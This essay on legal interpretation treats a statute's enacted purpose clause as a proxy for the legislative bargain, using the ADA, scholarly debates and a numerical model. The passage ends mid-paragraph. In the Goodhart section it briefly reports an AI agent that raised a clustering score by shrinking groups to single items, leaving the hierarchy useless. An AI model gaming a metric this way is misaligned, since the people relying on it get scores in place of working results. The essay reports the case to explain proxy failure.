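# A Statute's Stated Purpose as a Proxy Objective: Goodhart Effects in Legal Interpretation

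## What is a statute's stated purpose, and what does it mean to call it a proxy?

A stated purpose, or enacted purpose, is a statement of a statute's aims that the legislature passed as part of the statute's text. It usually appears near the beginning, before the operative provisions, which create duties, powers, exceptions, penalties and limits. Judges have disagreed for centuries about how much it should influence their reading of the rest. A stated purpose is a short substitute for a complicated agreement among legislators, and one worry about relying on it too heavily is that such substitutes tend to work badly when people pursue them single-mindedly. A closely related worry arises in economics and machine learning.

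The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), for example, is the main US federal law against disability discrimination. Its purpose section, as published by the Department of Justice in *Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, As Amended*, lists four aims. The first is to establish a "clear and comprehensive national mandate" for eliminating discrimination against people with disabilities.

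The operative provisions stop well short of eliminating discrimination. The employment rules bind only employers with fifteen or more employees. According to the Department of Labor's *Titles I and V of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990*, the threshold was twenty-five for the first two years, starting in July 1992. An employer may refuse an accommodation that would cause "undue hardship", meaning significant difficulty or expense given its resources. The employment rules do not cover tax-exempt private clubs. Religious bodies may prefer applicants of their own faith and may require staff to follow their tenets. A person who currently uses illegal drugs has no claim when the employer acts on that use. A transit authority that rebuilds an old vehicle for a historic route may leave out changes that would significantly alter the vehicle's character.

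Some of these limits can be read as refinements of the aim. One could argue, for instance, that an employer who declines a ruinously expensive accommodation has not discriminated at all. The fifteen-employee floor is harder to explain that way, because no account of what discrimination is would produce that number. A shop with fourteen employees that rejects an applicant because she uses a wheelchair has discriminated in any ordinary sense, but the employment rules do not apply to it. Someone who read only the purpose section could not guess that the floor exists, although the fourth aim, which mentions only "the major areas of discrimination", might make a careful reader suspect some limit.

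### Purposes, preambles, findings and legislative history

Several other kinds of text resemble a stated purpose, but lawyers treat them differently. The closest is the preamble, which traditionally opens with "whereas" and stands before the enacting clause, the formula ("Be it enacted by...") that turns what follows into law. *The Enacted Purposes Canon* (Stack, 2019) recounts that English judges of the sixteenth century enlarged or narrowed statutes according to their "equity", and that drafters began adding preambles so that judges would rely on Parliament's reason for an act rather than their own. The statement of purpose thus began partly as a restraint on judges. In 1889, however, the US Supreme Court held that a preamble is "no part of the act" and can help only where the act's words are doubtful. An enacted purpose may use the same words as a preamble, but it comes after the enacting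 clause and is therefore part of the act, so the Court's reason for discounting preambles does not apply to it.

Findings are the legislature's account of the problem. In the ADA, Congress found, among other things, that society has tended to isolate people with disabilities and that discrimination persists in employment, housing, transport and other areas. Shobe, in *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes*, writes that Congress usually uses findings to explain why it acted and purposes to explain what it hoped to achieve. But Congress often puts purposes among its findings, and it also uses findings to show that it has the constitutional power to pass the law.

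Legislative history consists of committee reports, floor speeches and similar records that legislators produce while working on a bill but never enact. Stated purposes often read much like these records, partly because political staff, rather than technical drafters, tend to write them. But both houses vote on a stated purpose, and the president signs it. It can still be hard to find, because the office that compiles the US Code, the subject-by-subject arrangement of federal law, commonly moves purposes into the notes, where they remain law. In the official text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, the purposes of the 2008 law that broadened the ADA appear only in a note beneath the original purpose section.

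A stated purpose also differs from one that a judge infers. In *The Legal Process*, their influential mid-century teaching materials, Henry Hart and Albert Sacks set out an order of inquiry that Stack thinks later readers have overlooked. The judge first looks for an enacted statement of purpose, and accepts it if it bears on the question, was meant to guide interpretation and fits the rest of the statute. If no statement meets those conditions, the judge attributes a purpose by supposing that reasonable legislators were pursuing reasonable aims. The legislature may never have held a purpose inferred this way. Enacted purposes don't carry that risk, so the trouble with them must have another source.

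Stated purposes are common in important legislation. Shobe searched the *Statutes at Large*, the official record of the laws Congress passes, for the years 1985 to 2011. Of 6,680 laws, 1,411 (21%) contained findings, purposes or both. Of the 751 laws that were at least twenty pages long, 476 (63%) did, so these provisions are more common in the statutes that people are most likely to fight over in court.

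Counted separately, purpose provisions are rarer, and estimates of their frequency differ. Using Shobe's tables, Stack reports that about 8% of the laws had purpose provisions, but he also counts 760 laws with purposes, which is 11% of the total. The 8% figure may be a mistake, since it matches the share of laws with both findings and purposes (542 laws, by subtraction). Stack's earlier estimate for laws passed between 2001 and 2010 was 13%, but he also counted statements under the heading "policy".

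According to Shobe's yearly totals, the 760 laws list 4,686 separate purposes, or about six each. The ADA, with four, is typical in having several. An interpreter who refers to "the purpose" of such a statute has usually chosen one item from the list or summarized the list, and the result already differs from what the legislature passed.

### Purposivism and textualism

Purposivism is the practice of reading a statute's words in light of what the statute is meant to achieve. A 2018 Congressional Research Service report illustrates the need for it with a rule that law teachers have used for decades, "no vehicles in the park." Does the rule keep out an ambulance, or an army truck that the city wants to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial? A purposivist asks what problem the rule-maker was trying to solve and chooses the reading that addresses it. If the aim was to keep people on the paths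 safe, the city may mount the truck. Purposivists argue that this approach obeys the legislature, because legislators pass laws to get something done. Critics reply that a large assembly may share no single aim, and that a judge who looks for one may substitute his own.

Textualists give a statute's enacted words priority and distrust purposes inferred from outside them. Their central argument is that statutes are compromises. As Kovner (2025) explains the argument in *Are We All Textualists Now?*, a bill's proponents may have one set of goals, while others whose votes they need insist on limits that serve quite different ones. This is the reasoning behind the saying that no statute pursues its purpose at all costs. Textualists conclude that the words are the only reliable evidence of the deal, but they do not exclude purpose entirely. Justice Antonin Scalia, the best-known textualist of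 his time, allowed judges to consider purpose if they drew it from the text itself, described it as concretely as possible and, except for obvious drafting errors, never used it to contradict or supplement the text.

A stated purpose is part of the statute's text, so textualists have reason to consider it. Shobe and Stack both see it as common ground between textualists and purposivists. They have a point, but the two camps can agree that a purpose clause counts and still disagree about how much it should affect interpretation. Scalia and his co-author Bryan Garner would let it guide a choice among readings that the operative words already permit. Stack would go further and exclude any of those readings that conflict with an enacted purpose. He takes his principle from *King v. Burwell*, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on health insurance subsidies, where the Court wrote that it could not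 read federal statutes "to negate their own stated purposes". Even Stack's version only excludes readings that defeat the purpose, and does not tell a judge to pick whichever reading serves the purpose most.

Textualism is the dominant method on today's Supreme Court, which starts with the text and in many cases looks no further. Kovner, a federal trial judge who once clerked for Scalia, accepts this in her March 2025 lecture, printed in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy* in 2026. But she argues that purpose has kept a place under other names, chiefly "context" and "history". One example is *Fischer v. United States* (2024), which arose from the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. The majority read an obstruction offence narrowly, partly because Congress had passed it to close a gap exposed by the Enron accounting scandal. Kovner reads this as an inference about what a reasonable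 legislator would have wanted, whatever the majority called it, and she finds similar reasoning among both conservative and liberal justices. Her three cases all concern purposes that the justices inferred, so they are good evidence that purposive reasoning survives on the Court but weaker evidence of how the present justices would treat a purpose that Congress enacted.

### Proxies, targets and Goodhart's law

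A proxy objective is a goal or measure that someone pursues in place of another, the target, that is harder to state or observe. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for learning. Optimising a proxy means searching for the choice that scores highest on it, and optimisation pressure is how far that search moves from ordinary choices. A school applies little pressure if it switches to a slightly better textbook to improve marks, and a great deal if it drops every subject that the exam leaves out.

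The idea that pressure spoils a proxy is usually named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary management for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, he joked in passing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had noticed steady relationships between the quantity of money and the wider economy, but these broke down once the banks began to steer by them. An unsigned blog post, *goodharts law* (2018), reprints what reads as Goodhart's own recollection. On that account, the oil shock and inflation of the period would have weakened the relationships somewhat anyway, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, clarifies that the law concerns regularities that are genuine but depend on the institutions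 in force when the data were collected.

Later writers extended Goodhart's law to almost any proxy that fails under pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal *G* but can act only on a measure *M*, so it allows only states of the world in which *M* is at least some threshold *c*. Raising *c* is one way to apply optimisation pressure. A Goodhart effect occurs when such pressure causes the statistical relationship between *M* and *G* to collapse.

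- *Regressional*: choosing for a high proxy also chooses for whatever noise separates the proxy from the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone, to borrow an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets very tall players who are less good than their height suggested.
- *Extremal*: at extreme values of the proxy, the relationship that held in ordinary conditions no longer holds. Gaining weight is a sign of health in an underfed child and stops being one long before obesity.
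- *Causal*: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who raises every pupil's marks by ten points has taught nobody anything.
- *Adversarial*: other people, with goals of their own, exploit the proxy. The standard story, which may be legend, is of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras.

These effects vary in severity. The regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it can be mild. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the simple case *M* = *G* + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between measure and goal. If ξ follows a normal distribution, very large errors are rare, and optimising the measure only weakens its link to the goal. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are comparatively likely, and the link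 reverses, so that among the highest values of *M*, a higher *M* tends to go with a lower *G*.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a software example that resembles the extremal kind. An AI agent was trying to improve a system that sorts items into nested groups, and its score measured how well the items in each group belonged together. The agent found that it could raise the score by making more and smaller groups. At the deeper levels, each group shrank to a single item, which scored perfectly because an item always belongs with itself, but the hierarchy was useless. Smaller groups are often better up to a point, but the score did not reflect where that point was. The engineers added a limit and further measures of usability, but in fifteen runs the agent never satisfied all three usability criteria at once.

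### The argument in four premises

Calling a statute's stated purpose a proxy means that it stands in for something else, the target, though people disagree about what the target is. In the argument discussed here, the target is the legislative bargain, meaning the aims, means, limits and concessions that together secured enough votes to pass the statute. Some would instead treat the rule as the proxy and the purpose as the target. The optimiser is whoever chooses among possible readings or actions based on which most advances the stated purpose. It could be a judge, an agency official or an AI system instructed to carry out the statute.

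Goodhart's original remark applies only loosely to statutes, because he had data series in mind and a purpose clause is not a number. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that even their own categories do not match what he was discussing. The extremal variant still carries over, since it requires only a relationship that holds in familiar conditions and a search that goes beyond those conditions. A conscientious judge could produce it without any cheating or measurement error.

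1. The enactors struck a bargain. The legislators, and the executive whose assent the bill needed, did not all want the same thing, and they settled on a package that enough of them could accept.
2. The purpose clause states only part of that bargain. It gives one or more aims, and leaves most of the limits and concessions to the operative provisions or to silence.
3. Over an ordinary range of cases, the clause and the bargain agree. When a large company refuses to interview blind applicants, a ruling against it serves the ADA's stated purpose and also lies within what the enactors accepted.
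4. Strong pursuit of the clause leaves that range. The reading that does the most for the stated purpose is likely to be one that gives the unstated limits little or no weight.

Anyone who pursues the clause hard enough will therefore reach outcomes that the enactors never accepted. Much of this restates the textualist point about compromise. The new claim is that a purpose can be a sound guide when an interpreter relies on it lightly and become a bad one as the same interpreter relies on it more heavily.

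That claim depends on how large the gap between clause and bargain can become. Suppose, artificially, that one could score every possible outcome by the clause and by the bargain on a common scale, and that the two scores never differed by more than some small amount ε. Then the best outcome by the clause would score, by the bargain, at most 2ε below the best possible outcome, however hard anyone searched, and the argument would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes, for AI systems, an error known to be small everywhere from one that looks small on tested cases but may be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches. Premises three and four together amount to the claim that statutes have the second kind of error.

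The ADA suggests where the gap could widen. A judge cannot read "15 or more employees" as five, so the purpose clause has little effect on the numerical threshold. "Undue hardship" leaves more room for interpretation. A ruling that a modest expense is not undue advances the stated purpose of eliminating discrimination and preserves the defence, as does a ruling that a somewhat larger expense is not undue. Each further increase would still serve that purpose, but eventually no expense would be undue and the limit Congress enacted would never apply.

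## What does a purpose clause leave out of the bargain behind it?

Many limits in a statute are there because someone whose vote mattered asked for them. Suppose some legislators want cleaner rivers and draft a bill that opens with its purpose, "to restore the nation's rivers to health", and then bans the discharge of certain pollutants. In a legislature like the US Congress, the bill has to get past several veto points, the stages at which some person or group can stop it. A committee must approve it, two chambers must pass it in identical words, and if the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override the veto.

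The committee's chair represents dairy farmers, and she will not hold a vote until the sponsors exempt farms with fewer than 200 cows. In the first chamber, 41 of the 100 members support the bill as it stands. Another eight, from towns with old sewage works, join once the sponsors cap what any town must spend and give towns six years to comply. Five more, who worry about public spending, join once the sponsors limit enforcement spending to $80 million a year. The bill now has 54 votes, and each of these two groups is a pivotal bloc because the bill would fail without it. In the second chamber, the sponsors win the last vote they need by adding money for a hospital in one member's district. The president's advisers dislike the criminal penalties, so the sponsors replace them with fines.

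Nobody has changed the opening sentence. The farmers and the towns did not object to healthy rivers, but they did object to paying for them, so they bargained over the operative provisions.

Real bills go through similar exchanges. Selby, in *Must Courts Respect Hidden Legislative Bargains?*, collects several from Supreme Court opinions. The Quiet Title Act of 1972 lets people sue the federal government over the ownership of land, but only within twelve years. Congress and the executive branch agreed on that limit in a deal that also removed a grandfather clause from the bill. In another case, Congress first considered letting the regulator challenge any mutual fund adviser's fee that was not "reasonable". The industry objected, and Congress imposed a "fiduciary duty" instead. Some concessions involve no negotiation. Selby points out that a legislator drafting a gun-control bill might insert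 an exemption simply to avoid a fight with the National Rifle Association.

### What the sentence drops

Frank Easterbrook, who later became a federal appeals judge, described the gap between a goal and a statute in "Statutes' Domains" (1983), in a passage that Stack quotes and treats as one of the foundations of textualism. A legislature that wants Goal X can name the goal and leave courts or agencies to design the rules, or it can choose Rule Y itself as the way to pursue X. In the second case, Y shows how much the legislature valued X, how it wanted to achieve X, and "where to stop in pursuit of X". A court that adjusts Y to get more of X overrides those choices.

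The river bill's purpose sentence omits each of them. It gives no spending limit, although the legislators capped both the towns' spending and the enforcement budget. It doesn't specify the means, so a reader could not tell whether the statute bans pollutants, taxes them or pays factories to stop. It sets no stopping point, so a farm with 150 cows seems as good a target as one with 1,500. It also leaves out the hospital, which no sponsor would want to mention in the first line of an environmental law.

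One could call this compression, and it can't be reversed, because many different bargains would produce the same purpose clause. If the exemption had covered farms with up to 500 cows, or the towns had won ten years, the clause would still read "to restore the nation's rivers to health". The operative provisions do record the terms of the deal, though not who wanted what, or why.

Economic theories of legislation from the 1980s and 1990s suggest that purpose clauses systematically leave out parts of the bargain. As Stack summarizes them, these theories treat a statute as a contract between contending interests and explain its contents by the influence of organised groups, the cost of bargaining and legislators' wish for re-election. Some scholars concluded that courts should enforce the contract as written, including the parts that benefit only the group that asked for them.

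John Manning, the leading academic defender of modern textualism, developed the point in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?* (2006) and related articles. He argues that legislators need a dependable way to fix how far they are willing to go, and that only precise words provide one. If judges let a general purpose override the details, a member with the power to demand a concession could never be sure of receiving it. Manning also finds support in the Constitution. A bill must pass two chambers that represent voters differently, and small states have equal weight in the Senate, so in practice a bill often needs more than a bare majority of the country behind it. Selby explains that Manning infers from this that the system is designed to let minorities insist on compromise as a condition of their assent, and a judge who overrides the compromise takes back what the minority won.

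This argument is strong where a limit is explicit, like the 200 cows. It is weaker where the legislature took Easterbrook's other route and named a goal for an agency to pursue. The agency then carries out the legislature's decision by choosing rules, and there may be no agreed stopping point for the purpose clause to omit. Many statutes do both, fixing some terms and delegating others.

### How the clauses are written

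Congress's drafting manuals suggest that purpose clauses don't get the same care as the terms of a deal, so negotiators may not treat them as terms. Both houses employ nonpartisan lawyers, in the Offices of the Legislative Counsel, who turn policy decisions into statutory language. Shobe found that, under the House office's 1995 manual, these lawyers should discourage clients from including findings and purposes, which are "more appropriately and safely dealt with in the committee report". If the client insists, the lawyer should ask the client for a draft. Under the Senate's milder 1997 manual, a purposes section can be a useful summary, but the client still writes the first version. One reason for the caution, given in a private handbook that Stack cites, is that a purpose statement may encourage a judge to bend the law away from what the client meant.

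Shobe cites these manuals as evidence that political staff, who work closely with the members, write almost all of these clauses. He also thinks the clauses often work as a kind of press release. They are short, come first, and use plain language, so they suit readers who don't read as far as the definitions. He names other likely audiences, including agencies, courts, and legislators outside the committee that wrote the bill.

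*Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman 2013), the largest survey of the people who draft federal statutes, put 171 questions to each of 137 congressional staffers, divided about equally between the parties and the two chambers. Shobe notes that none of the questions concerned enacted findings or purposes, but some of the answers bear on purpose clauses. The survey confirmed that members of Congress do not do the actual drafting. Staffers also knew that courts try to give every word in a statute a separate effect, but said they often ignore this rule by adding redundant language to satisfy political stakeholders. If staffers do that in the operative text, a phrase in the purpose clause would seem an even easier way to please someone. That is an inference, which Gluck and Bressman did not test.

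Their companion article, as Shobe reports it, adds that legislators strike deals in "bullet points" or "rough outlines", which the professional drafters then turn into statutory text. This complicates the textualist account, because if members agree on an outline and never read the final wording, some of the fine detail may come from a drafter's judgement about what the outline implied.

Shobe examined the history of several bills and found that findings and purposes are usually added early, often before the committee reports, and sometimes survive unchanged for years. A bill against cigarette smuggling gained its findings and purposes in 2006, and they were unchanged when it became law in 2010, so the findings still relied on figures from 2005. The sponsors of the Americans with Disabilities Act dropped one purpose and added another after the first bill of 1988, but the versions introduced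 in May 1989 already had the four purposes that became law the following year. The two houses did not revise those purposes to reflect whatever they settled about thresholds and defences in the meantime.

A clause with that history describes what the sponsors wanted before they made concessions to get it. This is the best evidence for the compression claim, but it comes from a handful of bills, and Shobe also found bills in which committees had reworked the findings or purposes.

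### The case for treating the clause as part of the deal

Shobe draws nearly the opposite conclusion from much of the same material. Because Congress voted on the clause along with everything else, it belongs to the bargain as fully as any exemption does. Nothing in the statute requires an interpreter to treat the exemptions as the real bargain and discount the clause. He also suspects that members are more likely to read the clause than anything else in the bill. They have little time and deal with legislation in general terms, and the clause may be the closest thing in the enacted text to the outline they agreed on. That would also make it harder for a lobbyist to slip a distortion past them in the clause than in a provision hundreds of pages into the bill.

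No one has measured how often members read purpose clauses, and Shobe presents the point as a likelihood. But suppose he is right. A member who read only the first sentence of the river bill would have voted for healthy rivers without knowing that small dairy farms were exempt. It would be odd to say she knowingly accepted the exemption. The bloc that demanded it did know about it, and the statute would not have passed without that bloc. So "what the enactors accepted" may differ among them. Some accepted something close to the clause, and others accepted the clause together with a limit they had fought for.

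Stack defends the clause on a different ground, that it states the most public-regarding part of the law. This is the part that does more than win a narrow group's support. He builds on Jonathan Macey, who argued in the 1980s that even a law written for a special interest usually carries a "public-regarding gloss", which makes it easier to vote for. If courts read the law in light of that gloss, the special interest gets less than it bargained for. Susan Rose-Ackerman went further and proposed that courts refuse to enforce provisions that contradict a statute's declared policy, which would press legislators to make the two agree. Stack's rule is milder because it only excludes certain readings.

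Macey and Easterbrook agree that the clause leaves out the favours that helped to pass the bill. Easterbrook counts the omission as a loss because the favours were terms of the contract, whereas Macey thinks courts do some good by giving them less than full effect. They disagree about whether a judge should be faithful to everything the legislators traded or chiefly to what they were willing to defend in public. But not every limit on a statute is a favour. The river bill's purpose clause omits the six years given to the towns, which might be a gift to mayors or a sensible allowance for how long it takes to rebuild a sewage works.

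Stack also answers Easterbrook's objection, arguing that a goal can't be separated from the rule, as the objection assumes, once a legislature has enacted it as part of the rule. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A sign that forbids sleeping in the station applies to a commuter who dozes off between trains. If the sign adds that the ban is meant to stop people from lodging or living in the station, it doesn't apply to her. An enacted purpose can therefore change what a rule means, and an interpreter who ignores it misreads the law. But the purpose in this example narrows the rule. It would not allow the stationmaster to ban suitcases on the ground that people who live in the station tend to have them.

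The textualists' best reply comes from Scalia and Garner. In a passage that Stack quotes, they doubt that any legislator who liked all of a bill's operative provisions would vote against it because of its purpose clause. If they are right, legislators have no reason to bargain hard over the clause.

Stack responds with two laws whose statements of purpose changed before enactment. While a House committee was considering the Endangered Species Act of 1973, Representative Breaux proposed a line about encouraging the states to run their own conservation programmes. The committee adopted it, and the final law included a stronger version. ERISA, the 1974 pensions law, declares a policy of protecting workers by requiring pension plans to insure against termination. An early House bill included similar language, an amended version dropped it, and the enacted law restored it in shorter form.

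These episodes show that some legislators cared about the wording, but not that anyone's vote depended on it. The Endangered Species example is the weaker one, because the sentence about the states ended up in the act's findings, not its list of purposes. The pensions example is stronger because the declaration names a means as well as an end. Shobe offers a further hint from the Violence Against Women Act, whose enacted findings were shorter than those in earlier drafts. One court thought that Congress had moved the rest to a committee report to keep the code uncluttered. Shobe thinks it more likely that the legislators disagreed and enacted only what could attract enough votes. If so, bargaining shortened the text. A purpose clause may likewise omit the points of conflict so that everybody can accept it.

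### Bargains that nobody can find

The argument so far assumes that the details of a statute record a deal. Selby objects that textualists often presume a deal without evidence of one. They reason that any odd provision might be a hard-won compromise, and that judges, who cannot tell whether it was, must apply the words as they stand.

Selby's main example is the dispute over the 2010 health insurance law that ended in *King v. Burwell*. The law offered tax credits for insurance bought on an exchange "established by the State". Read literally, those words excluded buyers in states where the federal government ran the exchange. A federal appeals court adopted the literal reading, partly because courts must respect legislative compromises. But the *New York Times* interviewed more than two dozen people from both parties who had worked on the law, and their accounts suggested a drafting error.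 Selby found no evidence that any lawmaker had wanted the exclusion.

*Barnhart v. Sigmon Coal* (2002) is a harder case. In 1992 Congress passed a law to pay for the health care of retired miners whose employers had left the industry, and declared that it wanted to "identify persons most responsible for plan liabilities". The law charged mining companies that had signed certain labour agreements, their corporate relatives, and firms that later took over those relatives. It did not charge firms that took over the signatory companies themselves, although those firms were more closely connected to the retirees. Six justices declined to fill the gap. They pointed to strike threats, heavy lobbying and a presidential veto of an earlier version, and concluded that the law was drafted as a compromise. Selby observes that they had no evidence of bargaining over this particular provision, only over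 the bill in general.

Selby gives several reasons to distrust the presumption that an awkward provision reflects a compromise. Only a few members may know about a backroom deal, and others might have voted no if they had known. Long statutes contain mistakes that nobody notices until a litigant looks for them. Professional drafters write much of the text, so a small inconsistency is weak evidence of a legislator's precise demand. Manning accepts that there is no empirical basis for deciding whether a given awkward provision came from a mistake or an unrecorded compromise, and rests the presumption on constitutional structure instead. Selby replies that a system can allow minorities to extract compromises without requiring judges to assume one wherever it is conceivable.

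The objection weakens the case against purpose clauses where a stated purpose conflicts with a strange gap in the operative text. The gap may be an accident, in which case the purpose clause left out nothing that anyone had agreed to. But Selby's examples all involve puzzling or missing words. A threshold of fifteen employees or a defence of undue hardship is clear and express, so no one needs a presumption to see that Congress meant to limit the statute's reach. Selby also accepts that courts should honour a compromise when the record reveals one. His argument therefore makes the compression claim doubtful for limits that an interpreter infers only from silence, but does not undermine it for express limits.

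### Statutes with several purposes

A statute that lists several purposes should leave out less of the bargain than one that states its purpose in a single sentence, because the list at least shows that the enactors wanted more than one thing. The federal railway act of 1976 declares policies of restoring the railways' financial stability and of fostering competition among all carriers. In a 2015 case that Stack discusses, the Supreme Court relied on both when it decided that trucking companies were a fair comparison for judging whether a state's diesel tax discriminated against railways. The two aims supported the same result in that case, but they would conflict over a rule that shielded railways from new rivals, which might make the railways more stable and the market less competitive. An interpreter who had only the first aim might readily adopt such a rule. One who had both would know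 that the rule put something the enactors wanted at risk, but not how much competition they would have given up for how much stability.

In a simple model, suppose the enactors valued an outcome *x* by adding up its success on each of their aims, with a weight on each:

*V*(*x*) = *w*₁*a*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*a*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ(*x*).

A purpose clause lists the aims, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, but gives none of their weights. Only the ratios between weights matter, so *n* aims leave *n* − 1 exchange rates unknown. The federal laws that Shobe counted average about six purposes each, so about five rates are missing per law. This model understates what the clause leaves out, because it treats the weights as constant and ignores fixed limits such as caps and exemptions. A long list may also give the interpreter more freedom. William Eskridge, whom Shobe quotes, warned that statutes can yield "cross-cutting purposes"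 capable of supporting several different readings.

According to Stack, David Driesen would have courts generally treat a statute's stated purposes as a complete list of its goals. This would stop judges from inventing others, but they would also give no weight to any unlisted aim that a bloc pursued through an exemption, such as keeping small dairy farms in business.

A list of purposes can restore a term of the deal if it is specific enough. While negotiating the Civil Rights Act of 1991, legislators fought over when an employer could defend a hiring practice as a "business necessity". They agreed that the phrase should mean what it had meant in Supreme Court decisions before a disputed 1989 ruling. The memorandum recording this agreement, which Shobe quotes, describes the final compromise as "reflected in the purposes provision of the Act". A purpose this specific limits how far the statute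 pursues its goal, and it reads much more like an operative provision than a general statement of aims.

### How to tell whether anyone bargained over a clause

The 1991 act has about the best evidence possible, because its negotiators wrote down that the purposes reflected their deal, and the act barred courts from consulting any other legislative history on the point. Evidence for other statutes is harder to find, but the methods courts have used for operative provisions would work equally well for purposes. In the mutual fund case, the Supreme Court compared successive drafts and noted what the industry had resisted. For the Quiet Title Act, it relied on legislative history that recorded the exchange. In a 1990 copyright case, as Selby recounts, the justices knew that authors, publishers and film studios had negotiated the language together, but not what each had given up. Knowing about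 the negotiation was enough to make them wary of drawing any overarching policy from the language.

The strongest evidence that a purpose clause was negotiated would be a change in its wording that coincides with a change in support. If a sponsor narrowed "eliminate discrimination" to "reduce discrimination in large workplaces" and a reluctant group then announced that it would vote yes, the new wording was probably part of the deal. An amendment alone is weaker evidence, because members also revise text for style or to please voters at home. A clause that stays the same from first draft to final law, while the provisions below it change repeatedly, was probably not negotiated. But the sponsors may have chosen mild words at the start because they expected a fight, and later drafts would not show that concession.

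Researchers could look for these patterns on a larger scale by comparing the introduced and enacted purpose clauses of the laws in Shobe's count and checking whether each clause changed when the exemptions did. They could also ask congressional staff whether anyone has ever withheld support from a bill until its statement of purpose changed, a question the 2013 survey did not include.

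## Why would pursuing a purpose harder lead away from what was agreed?

Suppose a river statute, simpler than the last one, has only two blocs behind it. Its purpose clause reads "to reduce pollution". Its operative provisions pay a subsidy to the river towns and require an agency to enforce "appropriate" limits on discharges, without specifying how strict the agency should be. If *x* is the stringency of enforcement and each unit of *x* removes 5% of the original pollution, *x* = 20 would remove all of it.

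Bloc A represents people who live downstream, and it gains 12*x*. Bloc B represents the towns. It gains a subsidy worth 40 and bears a cost of *x*², because the first reductions are cheap (mending leaky pipes) and the later ones are expensive (rebuilding whole sewage works). Both blocs are pivotal, and each would get 0 if there were no law. The blocs' joint gain is therefore

*J*(*x*) = 12*x* + 40 − *x*².

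Each extra unit of stringency adds 12 to A's gain and subtracts about 2*x* from B's. A gains more than B loses until 2*x* = 12, so the joint gain peaks at *x* = 6, where A gets 72 and B gets 4. B would have refused any law that left it below 0, which happens once *x*² exceeds 40, or *x* exceeds about 6.3. Once *x* passes 6 + √76, or about 14.7, the joint gain also falls below 0, and the blocs would together do better with no law.

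| Stringency *x* | Pollution removed | A's gain | B's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| 4 | 20% | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| 6 | 30% | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| 8 | 40% | 96 | −24 | 72 |
| 10 | 50% | 120 | −60 | 60 |
| 12 | 60% | 144 | −104 | 40 |
| 14 | 70% | 168 | −156 | 12 |
| 16 | 80% | 192 | −216 | −24 |

The statute serves its stated purpose better in each successive row, but the joint gain falls after *x* = 6. At *x* = 12 it is back to 40, the same as if the blocs had paid the subsidy and enforced nothing. An interpreter who judged each level only by the purpose clause would have no reason to stop before *x* = 20, where the river is clean, B has lost 360 and the joint gain is −120.

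### Beyond consent and worse than no law

A judge can raise stringency well past what B would have accepted before the law leaves the two blocs jointly worse off than they would be with no law. At *x* = 10, B is 60 worse off than if the bill had failed, so it would have voted no. But A is 120 better off, so together they are 60 ahead. A judge who chose that level could correctly claim that the law did the two blocs more good than harm, but that claim would be false above 14.7.

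The two tests also need different information. Testing whether B would have consented requires comparing only B's position with and without the law. Calculating the joint gain requires adding A's gains to B's losses, which makes sense only if both are on a common scale, such as money. Someone who thinks that clean water and town budgets can't be added together may reject the figure of 14.7 and still accept 6.3.

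Neither test measures whether the law is good for the country, since the fish and the taxpayers who fund the subsidy belong to neither bloc. A stringency of 10 might well be the best policy overall, but it wouldn't be the policy B voted for.

The highest *x* B would accept also depends on what B expected to happen without the law. If B had thought that state regulators would otherwise impose costs of 24 on the towns, it would have accepted any *x* up to 8.

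### If B had held out for less

If the blocs can trade money freely, the peak at *x* = 6 is a natural place to settle, because they can choose the level with the largest total and then adjust the subsidy to share it. But with the subsidy fixed at 40, B would get 4 and A would get 72, so B has a reason to hold out. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction in game theory, is the outcome where the product of the two sides' gains is largest. Here that is *x* ≈ 3.7, well short of the joint maximum.

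Suppose B held out for *x* = 4, and both blocs understood "appropriate" limits to mean that level. A gets 48 and B gets 24. The three thresholds don't change, because they depend on the blocs' gains and not on the deal they struck. But an interpreter can now depart from the deal without crossing any of them. If he raises *x* from 4 to 6, the joint gain rises by 4, and B still does better than with no law. Yet B loses 20 of the 24 it bargained for, and A gains 24 that it failed to win in the negotiation.

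Whether this is a Goodhart effect depends on the target. The purpose clause is still a good guide between 4 and 6 if the target is the joint gain, but it starts to mislead at 4 if the target is the agreed terms. An agency that enforced at *x* = 3 would also depart from those terms, but at A's expense. Easterbrook treats the legislature's choice of where to stop as part of the law, which suggests that the target is the agreed terms.

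B may have accepted some risk by agreeing to a vague word, as a defender of purposive reading could argue, but there is a limit to the risk it would accept. An even chance of *x* = 2 or *x* = 6 is worth 20 to B on average, a little less than a certain *x* = 4, and B might well accept it. An even chance of 2 or 10 is worth −12, and B would refuse it. B would therefore have agreed to a gamble only if it believed that the agency and the courts were unlikely to push the purpose very far.

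### Costs that the purpose clause omits

The river statute omits only one cost, but most statutes omit many. AI researchers have studied the general problem of objectives that mention only some of what matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) connects this problem to contracts, whose designers also have to turn a broad intention into terms that somebody can carry out.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so once the robot has used up any slack, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

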